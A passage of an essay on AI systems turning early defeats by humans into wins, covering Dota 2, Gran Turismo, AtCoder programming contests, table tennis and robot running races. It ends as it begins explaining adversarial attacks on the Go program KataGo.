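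Methods kept improving after the match. Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm for the six-player game, trained in eight days and played on a single node, according to Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess*. Brown said he didn't think anybody had expected it to be so cheap. The two games differ too much to convert this saving into a figure for the two-player game. Still, a team that lost at poker in 2015 and waited a few years would have needed much less computing power to win than Libratus did.

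## Rematches in video games and programming

Sandholm credited better algorithms for his group's poker win, but OpenAI attributed its reversal at Dota 2 almost entirely to more training compute. OpenAI Five lost twice in August 2018. By the following April, its training compute had increased eightfold, and it beat the world champions, a team called OG, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) reports that the company's researchers had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms but concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

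### OpenAI Five's losses and wins

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight over a map, and the first to destroy a particular building in the other's base wins. Each player controls one *hero*, a character with its own abilities, and can see only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. About eight times a second, the network took in some 16,000 numbers describing the game and chose an action without search. OpenAI trained it by self-play, using an existing learning method. The current version played itself in 80 per cent of the training games and played older versions in the rest, so that it would remain able to beat a variety of opponents.

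OpenAI's later technical paper lists the system's matches against strong human teams.

| Date | Opponents | Games won–lost by OpenAI Five | Choice of heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Teams chose; the audience chose in the loss |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Teams chose |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; Chinese star players | 0–2 | Set in advance by a third party |
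| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Set in advance in two games |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Varied |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Teams chose |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Teams chose |

The win over OG is weak evidence by itself, since an evenly matched team would win two games in a row one time in four. But OpenAI Five won all twelve of the listed games after August 2018, which an evenly matched team would do about once in 4,000 attempts.

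The turnaround also came before the famous match. OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium six weeks after its August losses, with only about one and a half times as many training steps as it had completed when it lost. Team Lithium may have been an easier opponent than the August teams. Two of the games against Team Lithium used the same line-ups as the August matches, so the system's later freedom to choose its heroes can't fully explain the turnaround.

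OpenAI reported that the version that lost in August had played about 10,000 years of Dota against itself, and that the version that beat OG had played about 45,000. The winning version had used 800 petaflop/s-days of training compute. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Compute grew eightfold while experience grew only 4.5-fold, at least partly because OpenAI had enlarged the network from about 44 million weights to 157 million three days after the second loss. Training compute, data and memory all increased between the two events, so we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed.

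More machines would not have produced the same improvement overnight. In small experiments, OpenAI used eight times as much data for each update of the weights, which takes about eight times as many machines. The network reached a given early level of skill only 2.5 times as fast, although the benefit seemed to grow as training went on. Reusing old games was a poor substitute for playing new ones, since learning took about twice as long when the researchers used each piece of game data two or three times instead of once.

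In the last few days before the August matches, the designers repeatedly changed the learning rate, which sets how much each update alters the weights, hoping for a quick and unexpected improvement. They later listed this among the project's "bloopers" and concluded that human intuition under time pressure was a bad way to choose such settings.

### Why the win rate exaggerates the gain

The version that beat OG won 99.9 per cent of its games against the version that lost in August. The Elo formula gives the difference between them as:

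400 × log₁₀(0.999 / 0.001) ≈ 1,200 points

At the rate Jones measured in Hex, eight times the compute would add only about 450 points. Dota may reward compute more than Hex does, but there are good reasons to distrust the larger Dota figure. OpenAI ran the comparison on the current release of Dota 2, but the August version had trained on an older one, so it was playing a partly unfamiliar game. OpenAI acknowledges this bias. The two versions were also closely related, and games between related chess programs exaggerate progress too. Finally, when the win rate is this high, small changes in it greatly alter the Elo difference. A win rate of 99.8 per cent would give 1,080 points, and 99.95 per cent would give 1,320.

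Results against people suggest a smaller gain. On 9 August, OpenAI Five won one of three games against Team Secret, which implies that it was about 120 points weaker, though three games allow only a rough estimate. A version 1,200 points stronger should lose to Team Secret about once in 500 games. Yet the final version lost about one in a hundred of the games that members of the public played to the end, even though hardly any of those people can have been as good as Team Secret.

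### A stronger version for a fifth of the compute

OpenAI trained the winning version in a single run over ten months, even though the game's publisher kept changing the game and OpenAI kept changing the network. To avoid starting again after each change, its engineers developed techniques they called *surgery*, which copy the old weights into a changed network without reducing its strength. When they added units to a layer, for example, they could set the new units' outgoing weights to zero, so the units had no effect until training changed those weights. The engineers performed surgery more than twenty times. They roughly estimated that the project would have taken 40 months without it.

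After the match with OG, OpenAI trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the game and the final settings. Training it took 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, about a fifth as much as the original, and it won over 98 per cent of its games against the version that had beaten OG. That corresponds to a lead of almost 700 Elo points, although this comparison is again between closely related systems.

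If the August version used 100 petaflop/s-days, an eighth of 800, Rerun needed only about one and a half times as much compute as that losing version. The eightfold increase was therefore not strictly necessary for a win. Much of it went on older releases of the game and on settings that the designers later changed. But OpenAI could not have trained Rerun in August 2018, because its researchers learned how to do so during the long run. Some of the extra compute produced knowledge about training that they could reuse without repeating that run.

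Dota 2 is still the clearest case of scale turning a defeat into a win, because the learning algorithm stayed the same throughout. OpenAI used eight times more compute, but Rerun suggests that less would have been enough.

### Seventeen heroes and four days of public games

OpenAI Five never won at the full game. Dota 2 had 117 heroes at the time, but both teams in the OG match had to choose from 17 of them. The rules also banned items that let a player control several units at once. After the August losses, OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but with the new ones the system reached only about the 95th percentile of players. It was still improving, though too slowly to reach professional level by April.

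In a separate experiment, using a pool of 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20 per cent. OpenAI took this as a sign that a system with many more heroes could become just as strong with a little more training. The failed attempt with 25 heroes is more direct evidence, because it concerned play at the level needed for a professional match.

The small pool also helped OpenAI choose its heroes. Seventeen heroes allow 4.9 million pairings of two five-hero teams, few enough for OpenAI to calculate its chances in every one before the match and look them up while choosing. All 117 heroes would allow more than 20 quadrillion pairings. The limit also kept professionals from using what they knew about the other hundred heroes.

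Five days after the OG match, OpenAI opened the system to the public to find out whether people could exploit it. Over four days it played 7,257 competitive games and won 99.4 per cent of them. But 3,140 of its wins came from games that people abandoned, sometimes before the fighting had begun. It won 99.0 per cent of the games that both sides finished.

According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, people lost 459 games before anyone won. The 115 players who won had an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI puts the 95th percentile at about 5,000. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the first winners were a Thai professional team and that another team won ten games in a row with the same plan. Its players spread out across the map, avoided large fights and used invisibility to attack buildings and escape.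 They also stopped the computer-controlled soldiers that accompany each team from reaching their base.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats ordinary game bots. That seems fair, since only 29 of 3,193 teams won. But a plan that won ten straight games looks very much like an adversarial strategy, even if it took skilled players to carry it out. Hand-written rules still controlled parts of OpenAI Five's play, such as buying most items, and Brockman called these "a clear weakness that won't change with training". OpenAI then retired the system, so other teams had no chance to practise the winning plan.

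### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony reversed a defeat in less than four months, with far less hardware. Its program, Gran Turismo Sophy, drives in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing game for the PlayStation 4. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes two team events in which four copies of the program raced four of the world's best players on three tracks. Points ranged from 10 for first place to 1 for last, and the final race counted double. The humans won 86–70 on 2 July 2021, and the program won 104–52 on 21 October.

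The program was already faster than the best humans on an empty track when it lost in July. It won all three time trials held at the same event.

| Track | Human driver | Human's best lap (seconds) | Gran Turismo Sophy's lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 |

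A team race requires other skills. Drivers have to pass, defend their positions and avoid collisions, which human judges penalize. Self-play prepares a program badly for this, because a human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the program would. A program that has raced only copies of itself won't be ready for that and may hit the car in front.

Wurman and colleagues therefore trained the program against a mixture of earlier versions of itself and the game's slower built-in drivers. They had to choose the mixture carefully because, in their tests, training against only the built-in drivers made the program too aggressive, while training against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive.

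Some important situations also came up too rarely in ordinary practice. For example, a driver can overtake on a long straight by using the slipstream, the area of reduced air resistance behind another car, but the chance may arise only a few times in a race. A retired competitive driver helped the researchers identify such situations on each track, and they made the program practise many variations. They included examples of each kind in every batch of training data, because the program could otherwise lose skills from one round of training to the next. The driver's knowledge helped choose the training data, but the program still had to learn what to do, whereas Sutton's essay warns against building human knowledge into the program itself.

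Between the two events, the researchers improved the training procedure and the selection of opponents, enlarged the network, and slightly changed its inputs and rewards. The July time-trial network had two layers of 2,048 units, and the October racing network had four such layers. To judge an action during training, they also began adding up the rewards from the next seven steps, instead of five, before relying on an estimate of the rest.

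None of this took much computing power. Each experiment ran on one graphics processor, or half of a newer one, and the racing versions trained on 21 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days. The game can't run faster than real time, so the researchers collected more data by putting up to 20 cars on each console. They tested several of their choices in races between programs, but didn't measure how much each contributed to the result against people. The larger network may have helped, but the July defeat had already pointed to a problem with traffic, and much of the new training addressed that.

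Luck is an unlikely explanation for the October win, although three races are a small sample and a single collision can change a result. The program took the first two places in all three races. In the third, one of its cars hit a human driver's in an early corner, left the track and fell to last place, but still won. An unofficial race against the same drivers immediately afterwards ended similarly.

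The humans had begun to improve as well. In the July time trial, drivers could watch a "ghost" of the program's car while driving. Gallo later cut his best lap at Maggiore to 114.181 seconds, slightly faster than the lap that had beaten him. The narrowness of the comparison also favored the program. According to Scientific American, Sony trained a separate version for each combination of car and track, whereas a human champion has to master many.

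### The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

The AtCoder World Tour Finals have two divisions. In the heuristic division, entrants write a program for an optimisation problem that has no practical exact solution, and the best approximate answers win. In the algorithm division, they write programs that solve mathematical puzzles exactly and efficiently.

Entrants in the 2025 heuristic final had ten hours to work on one problem, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). OpenAI's model led for most of that time before Dębiak overtook it. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of about 9.5 per cent. Dębiak had previously worked for OpenAI, where he helped to build OpenAI Five.

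That margin can't be turned into a rating gap, because the meaning of a point depends on the problem. A single problem is also a very small sample, and the model might have done better or ranked much lower on a different one.

Five months later, on 14 December 2025, a program from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular AtCoder contest. Sakana AI reports that the program, ALE-Agent, beat 804 human participants in the four-hour heuristic contest. Participants had to plan purchases of machines that produce apples, and of other machines that produce those machines. ALE-Agent called two commercial language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 4,773 times in total. It wrote many programs in parallel, summarised what worked and used the summaries to write better ones. Running it in the contest cost about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees but not the cost of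 training the models.

The winning program used *simulated annealing*, a standard method that makes random changes to a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Small changes alone rarely lead to a different overall plan, so ALE-Agent added large ones that rebuilt much of the plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to find it hard because he thought a high score would take insight from experiments. After reading the logs, he still thought humans were better at gaining such insight, but the program had made up for it with an overwhelming number of trials.

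One win doesn't show that ALE-Agent is better than the best humans. It had entered earlier contests without winning, and its rating across them would have placed it 66th among active participants. A strong but inconsistent entrant will sometimes come first if it enters enough contests. Still, a small company won using other companies' models, at a cost many amateurs could afford.

OpenAI returned to the finals in July 2026 and won both divisions. Understanding AI reports that organisers had picked a heuristic problem they expected to suit humans, and the contest now lasted two days. Dębiak told the publication that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

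In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the seven-hour contest. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists problems A and B at 900 points each, C at 1,500, and D and E at 2,500 each, so the system scored the full 8,300 points. The best of the 12 humans, tour1st, scored 4,300 by solving A, B and D. No human solved C or E.

Only the heuristic win was strictly a reversal. OpenAI's models had been too weak to enter the algorithm division in 2025, so they had no defeat there to reverse. Their improvement in that division may have been the larger of the two, but a record that counts only matches would not show it.

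The algorithm contest also gives some idea of what longer computation can do. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything in less than an hour. This time, problems D and E were still unsolved after two hours and several attempts. The system solved D after about three hours and E later still. According to The Decoder, Dębiak observed that AI had moved past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was completely helpless.

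### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has said much less about its programming systems than about OpenAI Five. The 2025 model was comparable to o3, an OpenAI model trained for extended reasoning, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the 2026 final that the new system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which was about to go on sale, with a small program that let it use more test-time compute. The system had no internet access. Minaiev said OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

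OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, the computing power used during the contests or the cost. It has also not explained how the software divided the work or what improved in those six months. Nobody outside the company can therefore say whether the 2026 system won because of a better model, more attempts or a better way to choose among those attempts.

A different system provides a rough substitute. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports results for a language model with 30 billion weights on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students.

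| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Before specialised training | 130 |
| After further training on programming problems | 291 |
| With repeated generation, testing and correction of solutions | 468 |
| Threshold for a gold medal | 438.3 |

Specialised training added 161 points and the extra work during the contest added 177, each about half of the gain. The split might have differed if the researchers had added them in the opposite order, since correcting solutions probably works better with a model that already writes fairly good ones. A much larger model with 550 billion weights scored 502 on the same problems.

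The researchers then built a system around the larger model and tested it on the 2026 Olympiad's problems under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. Two years earlier, according to The Decoder, an OpenAI system had narrowly missed a bronze medal in the same competition.

### The argument over fair conditions

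Wurman and colleagues concede that contests between humans and AI systems can't be entirely fair, because the two think differently and with different hardware. Gran Turismo Sophy received the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars and could track those behind it as easily as those in front, while human drivers had to use mirrors or look around. But the human drivers could change gears and adjust the traction control, and the program couldn't.

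The program also reacted in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 often quoted for professional athletes. The researchers retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions still beat the best human lap at Maggiore. Fast reactions therefore can't explain the program's lead on an empty track, though the test didn't cover races against other cars.

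OpenAI Five also received everything visible to its team at once, directly from the game, whereas a human has to move around the map and click on things to see it all. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, close to a typical human's 250. OpenAI did not think these differences significantly biased its results, but it had no version that played from the screen to compare against.

For programming, the argument is mainly about computing power. The Hans India's *Human Beats AI in Tokyo Coding Contest* reports that AtCoder supplied standard hardware to everyone in 2025. But a model comparable to o3 presumably ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the standard hardware can only have equalised the running of finished programs. OpenAI also sponsored both finals, which is an obvious conflict of interest, but the organisers chose a heuristic problem in 2026 to help the humans and offered an extra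 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the machine and came first.

Humans also get tired. heise online reports that Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of contests before his win. In 2026, AtCoder accepted no heuristic submissions between ten at night and eight in the morning. This gave people time to sleep, but if OpenAI's system could keep working, it gained ten hours of working time.

Equal time limits also don't restrict how many copies of a model can work at once. ALE-Agent made about 20 model calls a minute while each human worked alone. A spending limit could make such contests more equal, but it would have to be below $1,300 to exclude ALE-Agent, which spent that much to win.

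## Rematches in table tennis and running

Robots are a harder test than ALE-Agent of the claim that machines soon reverse their defeats. ALE-Agent's makers could get more attempts at a problem by paying for more model calls, but robot builders can't add attempts as easily, because a robot costs money to build, wears out and has to play in real time. In April 2025 robots lost to people at both table tennis and distance running. Within about a year they had won at both, though they have not played the best men at table tennis, and the running race had special rules for robots.

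### Ace's losses and wins

Ace is a table tennis robot from Sony's research division, Sony AI. It has twelve cameras and an eight-jointed arm that holds the racket. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), nine of the cameras locate the ball 200 times a second. The other three are event-based sensors, which register only changes in the scene and measure the ball's spin. A neural network uses this information to control the arm. Ace takes 20.2 milliseconds to react, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres before Ace reacts and 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table, before the player does.

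In April 2025, Ace played five elite players, who trained for an average of 20 hours a week, and two professionals. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that it won three of the five matches against the elite players. It lost to both professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, and won only one game against them. In December it played two more professionals and beat one of them, according to Gizmodo (2026). Dunham (2026) identified that player for Reuters as Mayuka Taira. Ace first beat a professional eight months after losing to Ando and Sone, about as long as OpenAI Five took.

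One win in two matches is little evidence, but Sony then ran a larger test. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores of 24 best-of-three matches that Ace played between February and April 2026. Ace won 17 of them. Its eight opponents were all professionals with a current or recent world ranking.

| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won–lost by Ace | Outside umpires |
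|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao | Women's 195 | 3–0 | No |
| 26 February | Shiomi | Women's 32 | 3–1 | No |
| 4 March | Ono | Men's 296 | 0–3 | No |
| 18 March | Shiomi | Women's 32 | 2–0 | No |
| 18 March | Okano | Men's 179 | 2–0 | No |
| 25 March | Kihara | Women's 13 | 3–0 | Yes |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | 1–2 | Yes |
| 25 March | Igarashi | Men's 211 | 1–1 | Yes |
| 21 April | Hirano | Women's 5 | 2–0 | Yes |

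Ace won 13 of its 14 matches against women and four of its ten against men. If it had been equally likely to win every match, the probability of a gap this large in that direction would have been less than 1%. The true probability is higher, because several matches were against the same person and so aren't independent.

Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals in the women's team event, thought that men with better serves or more power could break through the robot's defence. She guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Her guess for the men's ranking looks generous, because none of the four men had ever ranked higher than 99th and Ace lost most of its matches against them. A top-ten ranking among women is more plausible, but Kihara and Hirano ranked 26th and 31st in April 2026, so Ace has not yet shown that it can beat the ten best women.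 Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, acknowledged that month that "some people are still better than this system".

Ono, the only opponent Ace never beat, won all six of their games, although his best ranking was the lowest among the eight opponents. Two weeks later, Ace beat the higher-ranked Okano, who scored only 13 points in four games. Ace may have improved in those two weeks, or Ono's style may work well against it. If style is the reason, strength in these matches is not transitive, and no single world ranking could describe Ace well.

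### Opponents who had never played a robot like it

Fourteen of the 24 matches were internal tests without outside umpires. Ace won ten of these (71 per cent) and seven of the ten with licensed umpires (70 per cent), so the lack of outside umpires does not appear to have helped it. However, the opponents were different, and all the results come from Sony.

A bigger problem is that all eight players were playing Ace for the first time. Professionals normally learn how an opponent serves and which shots that opponent dislikes. Hirano said she usually predicts what a person expects and then does something else, but couldn't do this with a robot. Taira had the same difficulty in December and told Sony that Ace's lack of visible reactions made it impossible to sense which shots it struggled with. Sony published its research paper on Ace the day after Hirano's match, so these players had probably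 seen little footage of it.

People find weaknesses in Ace as they play it more. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten it and lost to it, noticed that when he served with complicated spin, Ace returned the ball with complicated spin. When he used a simple "knuckle" serve, the return was simpler and he could attack it. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Dunham that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and that his team is working on this.

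The early 2026 scores offer a little evidence about how fast professionals learn. If Sony listed them in order of play, Ace won six of its eight first matches against these players and nine of the 14 later matches on the same days. Its win rate fell slightly, as expected if the players were learning, but with so few matches the drop could easily be chance. Ryuzaki lost his first match 11–3, 11–2 and then won two in a row. Shiomi, the only one of the eight to return for a second session, won one of four matches in the first session and lost both in the second.

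But a few hours is not much time to learn. Deep Blue's designers guessed that preparation was worth 200 rating points to Kasparov. If months of study helped the professionals as much, Ace's 71 per cent success rate would fall to about 43 per cent. A guess about chess may not apply to table tennis, but it suggests that a second series against the same professionals could turn out quite differently. Sony could also retrain Ace in the meantime, so a fair test would have to give both sides time to prepare.

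### What Sony changed

Sony altered nearly every part of Ace after the April 2025 defeats.

| Kind of change | Details |
|---|---|
| Network size | Policy network about twice as large (4.5 million weights); critic network about eight times as large (51.5 million) |
| Data | Training shots from the April 2025 matches and from later tests against professionals |
| Simulation | Better models of the ball's flight and of its contact with the table and racket |
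| Training method | A reward for anticipating the ball; one network for nine kinds of shot, replacing a collection of networks |
| Serves | A more efficient search for good serves, practice with varied tosses, and mirror-image serves from the other side |
| Hardware | Stronger motors in two joints; over 4 kg less weight |
| Perception | Delay in detecting the ball cut from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds |

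The *policy network* chooses the robot's movements. The *critic network* estimates how well those movements will turn out, but it runs only during training, so Sony could enlarge it without slowing Ace down in a match. The policy network can't grow as much because it has to keep up with a control system that updates a thousand times a second. Unlike a chess program, a table tennis robot can't calculate for longer, because it would react later. Extra test-time compute helps Ace only if it comes from faster hardware.

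The larger networks are the clearest example of scale in the table. Sony AI reports that these networks substantially increased the reward Ace earned in training, but they also depended on recent methods for training large networks by trial and error. Sony hasn't published the training compute for either version or tested the changes separately against people, so we can't say how many of Ace's later wins were due to larger networks.

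Sony made several other changes to address specific problems. Training on faster, professional-level shots gave Ace less time to reach the ball, and the new reward encouraged it to start moving early towards a good hitting position. Using one network for nine kinds of shot (three directions, each with three types of spin) let Ace vary its play, which makes it harder to predict. Sony had previously practised serves in simulation with only one way of tossing the ball, and many of those serves failed on the real robot. Far fewer failed after practice with varied tosses, so Ace had more serves to choose from.

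Lighter parts and stronger motors let Ace accelerate faster and put more spin on the ball. Its shots are now about as fast as those of the professionals it played, but it still can't match their highest spin. Those professionals hit no harder than Ace's opponents of April 2025 but produced much more spin, which may be what separates them from merely elite players. Matching their spin may take another change to the arm. The 1.5 milliseconds saved in detecting the ball matter because a ball at 20 metres a second moves three centimetres in that time.

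Sony AI writes that it improved Ace mostly by retraining rather than redesigning it. This fits the view that designers can turn a loss into data and try again. But the rematch also required new motors, new parts and a better simulator, which buying more computers would not have supplied.

### Why practice in the real world is slow

OpenAI could run many copies of Dota 2 at once, but a real rally needs a physical robot and strong opponents, who are hard to find and get tired. Ace's 24 matches in early 2026 totaled fewer than 900 points. Safety also slowed the project. Ace's early opponents wore helmets, pads and glasses, and Sony removed some of this protection only after testing and certification. The team began in 2020 and spent five years moving from juggling a ball to cooperative rallies and then to matches.

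Sony uses a simulator to make up for the shortage of real practice. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* explains that the simulated practice starts from situations recorded in human play. The policy receives only what the real cameras would provide, including their errors and delays. The critic receives the exact state of the simulated ball and robot, which nobody could know in a real match, so it can judge each movement more accurately. The critic's feedback gradually trains the policy to combine imperfect measurements and anticipate where the ball will go. Dürr doubted that this method would work on a physical robot until he saw the results. The finished policy then controls the real arm without further training.

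But the simulated physics was sometimes wrong. For a long time, Sony's model overestimated how much air resistance slowed very fast shots, so it predicted that a hard smash would drop sooner than it does. More training in that simulator would only have made Ace better at returning smashes that followed the wrong path. The team discovered the error after Ace began playing stronger people, who hit harder smashes.

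Real data and simulated practice therefore have to improve together. A more accurate physics simulation made Ace more competitive, which let Sony record rallies with faster shots and more spin, and Sony used those recordings to correct the simulation again. Unlike self-play, this process needs people who can play more difficult shots than the robot has already faced. Ace would eventually run out of such players, but by then it would be beating the best in the world.

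Ace still makes some errors. Dürr says its returns of extreme smashes can land on the table in simulation but fly too far in reality. Ace also tends to hit the ball earlier after the bounce than people do, even when it would do better to move back. Nobody taught Ace this habit, which Dürr thinks may limit the variety of its shots. The team expects better exploration in training to help, which would take better methods and perhaps more computing power.

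A team can copy new weights to all its robots within minutes, but it has to manufacture a new motor for each one, a disadvantage compared with purely digital contests. Ace could still go from losing to professionals to mostly winning in a year because Sony needed only one good machine and could do most of the practice in simulation.

### The half-marathon for humanoid robots

Robots improved much more at the Beijing E-Town half-marathon, a 21.1-kilometre race. In April 2025, it admitted humanoid robots for the first time, in a separate lane alongside thousands of people. The organisers said no robot had a chance of winning, according to *Robots lose against humans in half-marathon* (Godbole, 2025). A year later, the winning robot beat the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

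| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots or teams entered | 21 | Over 100 |
| Finished | 6 | 47 |
| Winning robot | 2:40:42 | 0:50:26 |
| Winning man | 1:02:36 | 1:07:47 |
| Winning woman | 1:11:07 | 1:18:06 |

The human times for 2025 come from iRunFar (2025), and those for 2026 from Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) gives six finishers in 2025, while Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) counts only the four that finished within the four-hour limit. The figure of 47 comes from Our China Story's *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record! How much progress has been made?*, which puts the completion rate at just over 45 per cent, so more than half of the entrants still failed to finish in 2026.

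Most of the trouble in 2025 was mechanical. Caixin Global's *Beijing's Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They'll Be Back* (2025) lists poor stability, overheating and batteries among the problems. According to Bloomberg, one robot fell at the start, another lost its head and a third broke into pieces. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, fell once and used three batteries. A man running ahead with a signalling device on his back guided it. People controlled most of the others with joysticks.

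The 2026 winner, Lightning, came from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, which had been building humanoid robots for only a year, as iRunFar (2026) reports. A different company had built Tiangong Ultra, so the field reversed the earlier defeat, rather than a single company. Lightning steered itself. It had legs about 95 centimetres long, modelled on those of elite runners, and a liquid-cooling system adapted from Honor's phones.

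Roboticists who spoke to the press mostly credited engineering. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), Alan Fern of Oregon State University says there was no scientific advance in how the robots ran, and credits "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". Fern had helped build Cassie, a two-legged robot that learned to run in simulation and completed an outdoor five-kilometre run in 2021. Lightning probably learned to run the same way. Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan says that motors were already good enough for short distances, but that cooling limited long ones. If they are right, the method was available years before the win, but robots lacked bodies that could withstand 21 kilometres at speed.

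More teams and more support also helped. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) promised teams shared robot bodies, cheap computing power and help mapping the course, and promised the winner industrial orders worth more than a million yuan. Over 70 teams took part in a full rehearsal a week before the race, according to *Race to Start This Weekend!* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026). With five times as many entrants, the fastest time would tend to fall even if the average robot were no better. But Honor's robots took the first three places within about three minutes of each other, so Lightning's time wasn't one lucky run.

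The winning time fell by more than two thirds in a year, a far faster improvement than that in chip performance per dollar. This doesn't mean that robot bodies generally improve faster than chips, because Tiangong Ultra averaged less than 8 kilometres an hour, about the pace of a slow jog, which left others easy improvements to make. Lightning averaged 25 kilometres an hour, and another gain of the same size would require a two-legged robot to average 80.

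### Racing under different rules

The organisers gave the robots rules that no human runner has. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that one robot started every 30 seconds and that a judge in a golf cart followed each of them, recording battery changes, violations and penalties. To encourage robots that steered themselves, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled ones by 1.2, which decided the winner. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that another Honor robot, under remote control, finished first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the penalty raised its time to about 58 minutes, behind Lightning. Before the penalty, both robots' times were faster than the human record.

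Lightning also crashed into a barricade near the end and fell, and people had to help it up. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had criticised Sutton's essay, called the race "just a stupid publicity stunt". He pointed out that the robots ran on a course mapped in advance, with support crews behind them, and showed no ability to run safely among people. Brooks is right that the time is little evidence of what else the robot can do. But the claim here concerns narrow contests, and a race on a known course is one. The help from people is a more serious objection, because it means Lightning didn't quite complete the race alone.

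Reuters' *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half-marathon, showing rapid advances* (2026) reports that separate lanes prevented collisions. The lanes also made the task easier for robots by keeping human runners from exploiting their weaknesses. A table tennis player can find the shot a robot handles worst and keep playing it, but a runner in another lane can only run faster. Human adaptability therefore didn't help once engineers had solved the problems with heat and balance.

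The 2025 entry rules did limit the robots' design by requiring them to look humanoid and run on two legs, which excluded wheels. Designers can still change a robot's proportions, which no human athlete can do to their own body. Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres, to 1.05 metres, before the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026.

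At the first of these Games, in 2025, the winner of the 400 metres took 88 seconds, about twice the human record. At the second, a robot from X-Humanoid, the maker of Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's 9.58. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that three days later a Chinese robot ran the distance in 8.86 seconds. It hit a padded barrier at the finish, then fell over with sparks coming from its waist.

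## Why superhuman Go programs can still lose to people

Computers overtook the best Go players, yet people have since found ways to beat some of the strongest Go programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both without handicaps. A program only as good as its opponents would have about a 1 in 28 chance of winning at least seven of those eight games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that ELF OpenGo, a later open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Given that record, its true win rate against such players is very probably above 83 per cent.

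These results settled the question of *average strength*, which is how well a program does in ordinary play, as measured by an Elo rating. *Worst-case strength* is how well it does against the opponent best able to exploit its errors.

The claim that a machine's defeat is temporary concerns its average strength in ordinary play, and by that measure Go programs had beaten top humans by 2017. But expecting more computing power and data to fix whatever beat a machine also means predicting how it will perform in its worst case. Researchers have tested that prediction directly in Go.

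### How the cyclic attack works

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of copies of itself, and learned only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required access to the network's outputs but not its weights. The adversary began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

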